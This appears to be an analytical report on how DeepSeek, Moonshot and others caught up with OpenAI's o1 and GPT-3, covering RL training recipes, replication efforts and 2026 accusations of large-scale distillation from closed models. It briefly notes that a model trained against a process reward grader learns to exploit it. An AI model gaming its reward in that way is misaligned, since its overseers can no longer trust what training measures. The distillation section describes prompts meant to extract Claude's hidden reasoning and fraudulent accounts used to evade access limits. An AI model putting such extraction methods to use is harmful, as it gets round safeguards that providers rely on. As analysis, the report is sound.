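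Problems from the 2024 AIME, or discussions of them, had been online for months before DeepSeek trained R1, so R1 may have seen them in training. DeepSeek removed training text that shared runs of ten words or symbols with the test questions, but Guo and colleagues admit that this would not catch a paraphrase. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on it and o1 averaged 12.0, while V3 averaged 3.3 and GPT-4o 2.0. R1 could therefore solve problems it had not seen before, and was at most slightly worse at mathematics than o1.

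Ordinary users also rated R1 highly. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, the 24 January rankings adjusted for length and formatting put R1 in joint first place with o1 and an experimental Google model. The LessWrong warning that Chinese models were narrow and tuned to benchmarks applies less to R1 than to the November previews.

### What DeepSeek tried first

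DeepSeek had also tried the methods that outsiders attributed to OpenAI. Guo and colleagues report three problems with process reward models, which grade each step of a solution. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. The third problem is that the model being trained learns to exploit the grader. The researchers still found such graders good for choosing among several finished answers. OpenAI's launch post had mentioned this as one of the uses of a learned scoring function, so the post may have been accurate and its readers may have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

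Tree search failed for a different reason. Following AlphaGo, DeepSeek split answers into parts, searched possible continuations using a value model, trained both the language model and the value model on the results, and repeated the process. But a board game has a limited number of legal moves, while the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend from each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well enough to guide the next round. Guo and colleagues add that these failures do not prove either approach unworkable.

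DeepSeek first tried training with plain rewards for correct answers on two small models, of seven and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers got longer, they became more repetitive instead of better reasoned. The training worked only on larger models, with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. This may help to explain why academic groups looked for other methods. Qin and colleagues in Shanghai ran their experiments on a seven-billion-parameter model, and if they had tried plain rewards for correct answers, the training might well have failed.

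Size alone cannot have been the obstacle, however, because a small model in the same paper did improve. DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics, and the result scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The base model's earlier training probably mattered at least as much as its size, so knowing the method was most useful to a lab that already had an excellent base model. The larger runs fit this explanation too. After more than 10,000 updates, Alibaba's general 32-billion-parameter base model reached 47.0%, about level with the QwQ preview, while V3-Base reached 77.9% with essentially the same method.

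### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 in much the same way as DeepSeek trained R1. After a short round of fine-tuning on long worked solutions, it sampled several answers to each question and used their average reward as the baseline. It did not use a value model, process reward models or tree search. Moonshot reported 77.5% on AIME, 96.2% on MATH-500 and a Codeforces result better than 94% of competitors. All three are close to R1's results, which DeepSeek also reported itself. Sixty-five days after presenting the mathematics-only k0-math, Moonshot had a general reasoning model that also handled images.

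Moonshot paid more attention than DeepSeek to answer length. It rewarded shorter correct answers more, which addressed the overthinking it had admitted to in k0-math. It also used the long-reasoning model to improve one that answers briefly. The brief version scored 60.8% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, so much of the gain from long reasoning carried over to short answers. Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot did not release its model's weights.

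DeepSeek and Moonshot converged on this recipe, which suggests that it was not especially hard to find for a lab that had strong base models and knew roughly where to look. This is weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be, because both labs had studied the same OpenAI launch post and published research, and Moonshot could have read about GRPO's group baseline as early as February 2024.

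### Choosing a clock

The lag behind o1 can be anything from five weeks to 14 months, depending on the starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Days until R1 and Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First press report on Q* | Late November 2023 | About 425 |
| Reuters report on Strawberry | July 2024 | About 190 |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview and publishes o1's scores | 12 September 2024 | 130 |
| OpenAI releases the full o1 | 5 December 2024 | 46 |
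| Version of o1 that DeepSeek used for comparison | 17 December 2024 | 34 |

The 130-day figure is the best measure of the parity lag in mathematics, because OpenAI published o1's AIME score in September and rivals knew from then on what they had to match. The 46-day figure correctly measures the gap between the two releases, but it is misleading as a response time because DeepSeek had its preview online 15 days before the full o1 came out. R1 had not yet matched o1 on science questions and factual recall.

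The final training took less than 12 of the 130 days. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 more. Guo and colleagues count 147,000 chip-hours including data preparation, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating these last steps with a known method. It excludes salaries, the small-model experiments and failed attempts that went into finding the method, and the base model, for which DeepSeek had reported about 2.8 million chip-hours.

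The timing of R1 may have depended more on when its base model was ready than on how long DeepSeek took to find a method. DeepSeek released its V3 model 105 days after o1-preview, and R1 only 25 days after that. It had presumably finished pretraining V3 some time before releasing it, so these dates are not conclusive. But even if OpenAI had published its whole recipe on 12 September, DeepSeek would have had to wait for V3-Base, or use a weaker model and get a weaker result.

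### How much DeepSeek found for itself

Soon after the release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, congratulated DeepSeek and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen was one of the few people who could compare R1's published method with o1's secret one, which makes him an unusually good witness, though he did not say which ideas he meant. The remark also suited OpenAI because it reminded people that OpenAI had found those ideas first, but Chen had no obvious reason to say DeepSeek had found them independently if he thought otherwise.

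DeepSeek's earlier work supports him. At least eight of *DeepSeekMath*'s 11 authors are among the 18 core contributors to R1. One of them, Junxiao Song, proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Two others, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, showed that rewarding only the outcome makes long chains of thought emerge. The failed experiments also support him, because a lab that had obtained OpenAI's recipe would have had little reason to try tree search.

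DeepSeek may still have benefited from OpenAI's models. V3's pretraining data included web pages with answers that OpenAI models had written, and some people accused the company of training on such answers deliberately. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper for Nature, could not completely rule out deliberate training, but he told Scientific American that other labs' replication attempts suggest the recipe works well enough without them (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*).

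A lab may also find a method independently after another lab's results prompt it to look. DeepSeek had an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024 but didn't release a reasoning model until November, after OpenAI had shown how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that o1 was the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of thought.

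One experiment could show how far DeepSeek had got before o1 launched on 12 September. Guo and colleagues write that they used Qwen2-Math-7B "prior to the launch" of o1, to be sure that the base model had not been trained on a reasoning model's output. If they mean that they did the training run before the launch, DeepSeek already knew that rewarding correct answers could almost triple a small model's AIME score, and o1 mainly prompted it to try the same thing on a bigger model. But they may mean only that Alibaba had released the base model by then, in August, which would be enough to rule out such training data. In that case, the run could have come after o1, and DeepSeek may have needed o1 to get the idea.

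## GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 as cases with published recipes

OpenAI hid the methods behind GPT-4 and o1. Models whose developers published their methods can help us judge how much time this secrecy gained OpenAI. In late May 2020, OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-3, and in January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained R1. Chinese labs took 16 to 26 months to match GPT-3, while other groups had working, smaller-scale versions of R1's method within weeks.

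### What the GPT-3 paper gave away

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives most of the numbers another lab would want when copying the model. The full model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and each layer represented a token as a list of 12,288 numbers. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million. The paper also gives the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, and lists the same details for seven smaller versions. It reports that 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, 22% from a smaller collection of better pages, and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

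OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model through an online service. It also did not release the software that divided the training among many chips, and it wrote little about what had gone wrong during training.

The GPT-3 paper's main result was that larger scale improved performance. Prediction error kept falling along a smooth curve as OpenAI used more computation, and the largest model could often do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt. Other labs could learn this without copying any of OpenAI's settings.

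### Chinese models on the scale of GPT-3

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviewed 26 Chinese models and is the source of most of the figures below. The last column gives the computation used in training.

| Model | Main developers | Date | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0 | 175 billion | 3,640 |
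| CPM | Tsinghua University, BAAI | December 2020 | 6 | 2.6 billion | About 8 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion | 796 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | Mid-2021 | About 12 | 1.75 trillion | Not published |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 16 | 245 billion | 4,095 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 19 | 260 billion | 3,634 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 26 | 130 billion | About 3,600 |

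The first Chinese response to GPT-3 came six months later with CPM, from Tsinghua and the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). CPM was about the size of GPT-3's 2.7-billion-parameter version, so it tested the idea at a much smaller scale than the full model.

Huawei and its partners were the first to attempt the full scale, in *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021). They wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3 because OpenAI restricted access to it and had trained it mainly on English. They used some of the published recipe, such as training a classifier to remove low-quality documents. But the sources OpenAI listed were in English, and the largest Chinese collections they knew of held about 300 gigabytes, so they had to filter 80 terabytes of raw text into a 1.1-terabyte dataset of their own. They also had to work out how to split a 750-gigabyte model across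 2,048 Huawei chips, at a time when a typical AI chip had 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory.

PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was probably trained much less. According to Ding and Xiao, Huawei stopped training after 40 billion tokens and used about a fifth of GPT-3's computation. The table of training steps in the PanGu-α paper implies about 410 billion tokens, but the smaller figure fits better with the description of the model as "under-trained". Zeng, Ren and colleagues published few-shot scores only for the versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, so there is no direct evidence of how close the largest version came to GPT-3.

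Wu Dao 2.0 attracted far more attention because it supposedly had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao call it overhyped. It was a collection of separate models, and no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tsinghua University's researchers later explained that this model was a mixture of 480 experts. Its total size is therefore a poor measure of its ability, and there is no good reason to count it as a match for GPT-3.

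Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, has a better claim. It was the first Chinese model in Ding and Xiao's table to use more computation than GPT-3. *Yuan 1.0* (2021) reports training on 2,128 graphics processors and five terabytes of Chinese text, and record scores on two Chinese benchmarks for learning from few or no examples. The model may well have been as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, but those benchmarks are not enough to show this.

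GLM-130B can be compared directly with GPT-3 because Tsinghua trained it on both English and Chinese. It beat GPT-3 by 0.9 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and by 5.0 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Tsinghua also reports that it did three times as well on BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks, but this holds only when the prompt contains no examples (an average score of 13.3 against 4.3). With three examples, the models are nearly level, at 15.0 and 13.2. This second comparison is fairer because GPT-3's speciality was learning from examples, and Tsinghua had mixed instructions for many tasks into GLM-130B's training text.

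The parity lag is therefore 16 months if Yuan 1.0 counts and 26 if it doesn't. Without Yuan 1.0, most of the lag came before work on GLM-130B began. Tsinghua's researchers conceived the model in December 2021, about 18 months after GPT-3 came out, and finished training it seven months later. They had trouble finding funding for such a large model because they planned to give it away. On 26 April 2022, Zhipu AI agreed to provide the chips, and the final training run started ten days later.

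During those seven months, the researchers found that the GPT-3 recipe covered only part of what they needed. They copied its 12,288-number representation directly. But they found little public information about how OpenAI and others had trained such models or what problems they had met, and more than 30 of their own preliminary runs failed. After months of unstable runs, they noticed that collapses tended to follow abnormally large gradients (the signals that determine weight adjustments) in the layer that converts tokens into numbers. Multiplying that layer's gradients by 0.1, which took one line of code, removed most of the trouble.

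### What held GPT-3's followers back

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most detailed study of how GPT-3 spread. Ben Cottier, who wrote it, examined nine models in 2022 and consulted about 30 experts. Western developers also varied in how quickly they followed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 but waited another year to publish it. Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy, after 23 months, and its accuracy was about 2% lower than GPT-3's.

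Cottier concludes that computing power was the main obstacle and engineering expertise the second. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, because data was much cheaper than chips and most of the ideas were public. His best estimate is that the computation for GPT-3 cost $12 million for the final training run and $49 million for the whole project. By 2022, better chips and public knowledge had lowered these costs, and OPT-175B took about $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total.

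Publishing the settings helped only a little. Cottier estimates that disclosing them saves a follower 8% of the computation needed for a copy, with a 90% interval from 1% to 20%. The volunteer research group EleutherAI probably saved about a month by using GPT-3's settings for a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks. These are one researcher's rough estimates, but they suggest that a well-staffed company loses little time when a rival withholds such details.

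The news that GPT-3 worked mattered more. Cottier ranks publicity about its abilities as the factor that most sped up followers, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but had not fully appreciated how useful such a model would be or how reliably scale would improve it. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a wide interval of one to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the company had already begun scaling up its language models, but GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

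Cottier found that excitement about GPT-3 grew enormously after the paper, once Twitter users began posting examples from OpenAI's online service. The demonstration seems to have persuaded people who had not been convinced by the published recipe.

Other organisations also filled in what OpenAI had left out. The chip company Nvidia developed and published Megatron-LM, software for dividing a large model among many processors, which Meta and EleutherAI used. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which outsiders each rebuild and publish a missing part until someone can put all the parts together.

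### The first copies of R1

DeepSeek published more than OpenAI had. Along with a paper, it released R1's weights under a licence that allowed almost any use. It did not release its training data or code, and the first version of the paper left out many of the settings. Even so, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, along with eight collections of worked solutions for fine-tuning.

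Most of those collections came from running R1. A group would gather problems, have R1 solve them, discard the wrong answers, and fine-tune a smaller model on the rest. The table shows the results for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had used the same approach to make the model in the first row.

| Project | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% |
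| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | About 80,000, in two stages | 73.0% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% |
| LIMO | 817, partly from other models and people | 57.1% |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen2.5 model of this size, the model reached only 47%. For a group with a mid-sized model, R1's weights were therefore more useful than its recipe. The scores should be read with some caution, because Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO explicitly described proper checks for test questions in their training data. But the differences are large, and training on a thousand good examples beat DeepSeek's direct reinforcement learning by almost ten points.

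Other groups tried the recipe. TinyZero applied it to a model with only three billion parameters. StepFun, a Chinese start-up, trained Open-Reasoner-Zero from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 129,000 problems. The phone maker Xiaomi trained its own seven-billion-parameter base model on 130,000 problems. TinyZero and Open-Reasoner-Zero both used the older algorithm PPO, which supports the view that GRPO was convenient but not essential to R1's success. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions a seven-billion-parameter model trained in the style of R1-Zero that scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a record for open copies of that kind.

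The model-sharing company Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing parts in public. It released 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four solutions from R1. StepFun then used this collection for Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the cascade that Cottier had described for GPT-3 was happening again.

Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) argues that R1 also changed how Chinese companies thought, as they went from asking whether they could do such things to asking how to do them well. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or nine-fold. These numbers are good evidence that companies became more willing to publish, but they do not measure how much faster anyone learned to train a reasoning model.

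### DAPO and the missing 17 points

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ran the most informative test of the published recipe with researchers from Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary GRPO to train the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model that DeepSeek had used. The trained model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. The researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details and tried to identify them. By 17 March 2025, 56 days after R1's release, their model had reached 50%.

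| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight every token equally | 42% |
| Replace questions that give no signal | 50% |
| DeepSeek's result, for comparison | 47% |

The first change was to leave answers that ran past the maximum length out of the update, which added six points. The program cut such answers off and by default penalized them, even if the reasoning had been sound up to that point, and this discouraged good reasoning.

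The second problem was the clipping rule, which at its usual setting gives no further reward for raising a token's probability by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 90% has a ceiling of 108%, so the rule doesn't limit it, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Likely tokens therefore gained probability quickly while unlikely ones hardly gained any, and some groups of answers became almost identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 times the old probability and left the lower one at 0.8. After ten rounds at the ceiling, a token that began at 1% would reach about 6% under the old rule and 12% under the new one.

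They then brought back a penalty for length, but a gradual one. An answer could use 16,384 tokens freely, and for a length L between there and 20,480 the program added

(16,384 − L) / 4,096

to the reward. A correct answer normally earned 1, so one with 18,432 tokens earned 0.5.

The fourth change corrected an imbalance in GRPO's averaging. The original method averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long solutions and was penalized only lightly for rambling ones. Counting all tokens equally added only one point, but Yu and colleagues say it made training more stable.

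The last change brought the largest gain, eight points. As the model improved, it answered more questions perfectly, and since GRPO gets no signal from those, less of each batch was useful. Yu and colleagues kept drawing new questions until the batch contained only those with mixed results.

They had also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model and rewritten their 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can check reliably. If the answer had the form k − m√n, for instance, the new problem asked for k + m + n. This method can miss mistakes, as the paper's own example shows. The paper gives the original answer as 11 − 2√6 when the correct one is 11 − 6√2, but k + m + n is 19 for both, so the program would have rewarded the wrong answer too.

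The table does not prove that DeepSeek used the same methods. Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another, so each gain depends on the order, and part of the 17-point gap may come from a poorly tuned first run. They also cite seven papers from other groups that met similar difficulties, but these are weaker evidence than they seem, since at least two date from 2024, before R1 existed. But DeepSeek later reported using a wide clipping range and a very weak drift penalty, which confirms two of their guesses.

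DAPO also needed half as many updates as DeepSeek's run. Both used 512 answers per update, so the comparison is reasonable, although DAPO generated extra answers that it discarded.

Following the R1 paper's description thus raised a model's score from near zero to 30%, roughly two thirds of the way to DeepSeek's score. A large company needed at most eight weeks to close the remaining gap. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow into large ones over a long training run, which helps explain why a correct description was not enough to reproduce the result. They published their code and problems, so the next group could start from a score of 50%.

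### Why R1's recipe spread faster

Part of the contrast with GPT-3 comes from what counts as a copy. GLM-130B was a full-scale model trained from scratch, while most of the early R1 copies applied R1's method to much smaller models. CPM, the small Chinese model that followed GPT-3 by six months, is a fairer match for TinyZero. None of the copies in Zhang and colleagues' comparison repeated the training at R1's size. The best AIME score among them was 76.5%, from a 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's solutions. R1 scored 79.8%.

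Even allowing for that, copying R1 was much easier than copying GPT-3. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million by Cottier's estimate, about 40 times what DeepSeek spent on the reasoning stages of R1-Zero and R1. Teams copying GPT-3 also had to collect hundreds of billions of tokens and keep a training run stable for weeks, while those copying R1 needed thousands of problems with known answers, and nearly all of these teams started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained.

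Base models and the low cost of the remaining step probably explain most of the difference in speed. Confidence in the approach had also grown. By 2025, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had all shown that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning, so hardly anyone still doubted that the effort was worthwhile, whereas in 2020 even Google had been unsure about scale. But doubt was probably not the main constraint in China. Huawei had PanGu-α within 11 months of GPT-3, so it must have taken the idea seriously early on, but it appears to have stopped after a fifth of GPT-3's computation.

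Cottier predicted in 2022 that secrecy about methods would matter more if computing power became less of a barrier while leading models stayed closed. Reasoning models came close to that situation. A lab that already had a good base model could run the training, so a few undocumented settings could delay it, whereas a lab without enough chips for GPT-3 could not have trained it even with every setting documented.

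## Training on a closed model's outputs

Training a mid-sized model on a thousand worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 improved it more than applying R1's own reinforcement learning method did. Anyone could produce such solutions, because DeepSeek had released R1's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private but sell access to their models. A lab that collects enough of those models' answers can train on them and gain some of the benefit of training methods it has never seen. In September 2026, American security agencies called this practice the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. Experiments suggest that it works very well as a shortcut for some skills but poorly for others.

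### How outputs can replace a recipe

The simplest method is imitation, in which a follower sends a closed model many questions and fine-tunes its own model on the answers, much as OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers from its contractors. The closed model's developer has already paid for the human rankings, reinforcement learning and failed experiments that made those answers good. The follower copies the result without finding out what the reward was or which settings worked.

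According to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton and others formally introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to train a small "student" model from a large "teacher". In the original technique, the student has access to the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token t the probability q(t) and the student gives it p(t), training minimises

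−Σ q(t) log p(t)

where the sum runs over all tokens. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A customer of a closed model usually gets only the text, so the follower minimises −log p(t) for the one token that the teacher happened to write. Suppose the teacher would continue a passage with "so" 70% of the time and "but" 30% of the time. A single answer contains only one of those words, but over many samples the proportions approach 70 to 30, and the average of −log p(t) approaches the sum above. Text alone can therefore teach the student the same thing, but it takes more samples. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert prefers "synthetic data", but the older word has stuck.

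A follower can also use a closed model as a grader. The follower's model writes several answers to a question, the closed model scores each against a list of criteria, and the scores become the rewards in reinforcement learning. This is most useful for tasks such as essays, where a program can't check the answer. A strong closed model should be harder to exploit than the learned reward models that DeepSeek used sparingly in training R1. Grading also avoids one limit of imitation, since the closed model can give a higher score to an answer that is better than any it would have written.

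### Hiding the chain of thought

For a lab trying to match a closed reasoning model, the model's chains of thought are usually more useful than its final answers. Every answer on the AIME math exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the official answers are easy to find. In a test by Qin and colleagues, o1-preview produced an average of 9,083 tokens per AIME problem. A lab that has only the final answers must use reinforcement learning, which works only if its own model already reaches some correct solutions. If it also has the full chains of thought, it can simply fine-tune on them.

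A lab that hides its model's chain of thought can keep selling the model while withholding the most useful training text. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. Anthropic normally gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

The defence is incomplete because a customer can still ask the model to explain its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The resulting text is a reconstruction and probably contains fewer false starts than the original reasoning. That would make it less useful for training, since the Shanghai group's small models learned more from solutions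 with wrong turns than from clean ones.

### What the students learned

Qin's group also tested distillation directly, in *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*. By 22 November 2024, 71 days after the release of o1-preview, they had found it much easier than their tree-based method. They collected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the existing solutions to be longer and more detailed. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B first on these, to get it used to writing at length, and then on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained from o1 through OpenAI's paid service.

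| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B trained on o1's solutions | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

Qin and colleagues' model roughly matched o1-preview on AIME. They say it surpassed o1-preview, but the difference is a single problem, and OpenAI's figure for o1-preview, 44.6%, is slightly above their model's 43.3%. Matching o1-preview with ordinary fine-tuning was still remarkable when most academic groups were struggling to guess how OpenAI had trained it. The comparison leaves out the base model's score before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the ability came from o1 and how much from Alibaba's base model.

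R1's visible reasoning appears to have been better training data. Training on 1,000 of R1's solutions brought a smaller Qwen model, with no special training in mathematics, to 56.7% on the same exam. This is consistent with the idea that hiding a model's chain of thought makes it harder to copy by training on its outputs, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. R1 was better at AIME than o1-preview and o1-mini, and Qin and colleagues compared the models at similar answer lengths, which may have lowered the score of the model they trained.

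Imitation worked less well in an earlier experiment with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' output was about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had picked up its style without its factual accuracy. More targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well.

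Qin's group found something similar outside mathematics. They fine-tuned Alibaba's general chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on about 5,000 of the o1 solutions plus Chinese translations.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J (open-ended questions) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| LIMA (open-ended questions) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| ChineseFactEval, general questions | 69.08 | 62.65 |
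| ChineseFactEval, resisting false premises | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| WildSafety (safe responses) | 92.0 | 86.5 |

Training on mathematics raised the model's scores on open-ended answers but did not improve its recall of facts. Its WildSafety score fell, which gives some support to the common American complaint that safeguards are lost in distillation. However, its average over three safety tests fell only from 94.3% to 93.0%, and the training examples had nothing to do with safety.

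The two results on imitation are easier to reconcile if fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-72B was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so examples of careful reasoning helped it a lot. The models that imitated ChatGPT had much less knowledge than ChatGPT, and training on a few more of its answers could not fill all the gaps. Epoch AI's comparison of versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs shows how much the result depends on the model being fine-tuned.

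| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's ability on MATH but scored less than nine points above guessing on GPQA, which has four options per question. It also did much worse than R1 on AIME, so lack of knowledge was not its only problem. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model could match the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

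Qin and colleagues also warned that a student model that only imitates cannot go far beyond its teacher, and that a lab that gets used to copying may never learn to do original research. The first limit matters less if the lab starts from the copied solutions and then applies its own reinforcement learning. But that requires practice problems, reliable rewards and the engineering to run them, which is much of the work the lab hoped to avoid.

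### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1's release, when it and Microsoft started investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained OpenAI's data. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI took its complaint to the House of Representatives' committee on China. The Taipei Times reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek was training R1's successor on the outputs it obtained. The same month, Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

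On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Shanghai company MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. Anthropic said it had identified them from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

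On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy US AI models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. But he also wrote that the copies did not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

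Anthropic then accused Alibaba in a 10 June letter to two senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could reach, so a single account might not have looked suspicious.

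| Company | Anthropic's accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

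On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) as well as the four companies that Anthropic had already accused, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also identified some of the products involved, saying, for example, that Moonshot had used GPT-4o's outputs to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5's outputs to train Kimi K3.

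Сизов reports that Anthropic raised its count that month to nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, and attributed 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba. That period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice.

These numbers come from companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and supports restrictions on selling chips to China, and its February announcement argued that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. Outsiders can't check its logs. But three American companies reported the same kind of activity. Anthropic also said it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and later matched its timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic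 to the new model within 24 hours. Large-scale collection likely took place, even if the exact totals are wrong.

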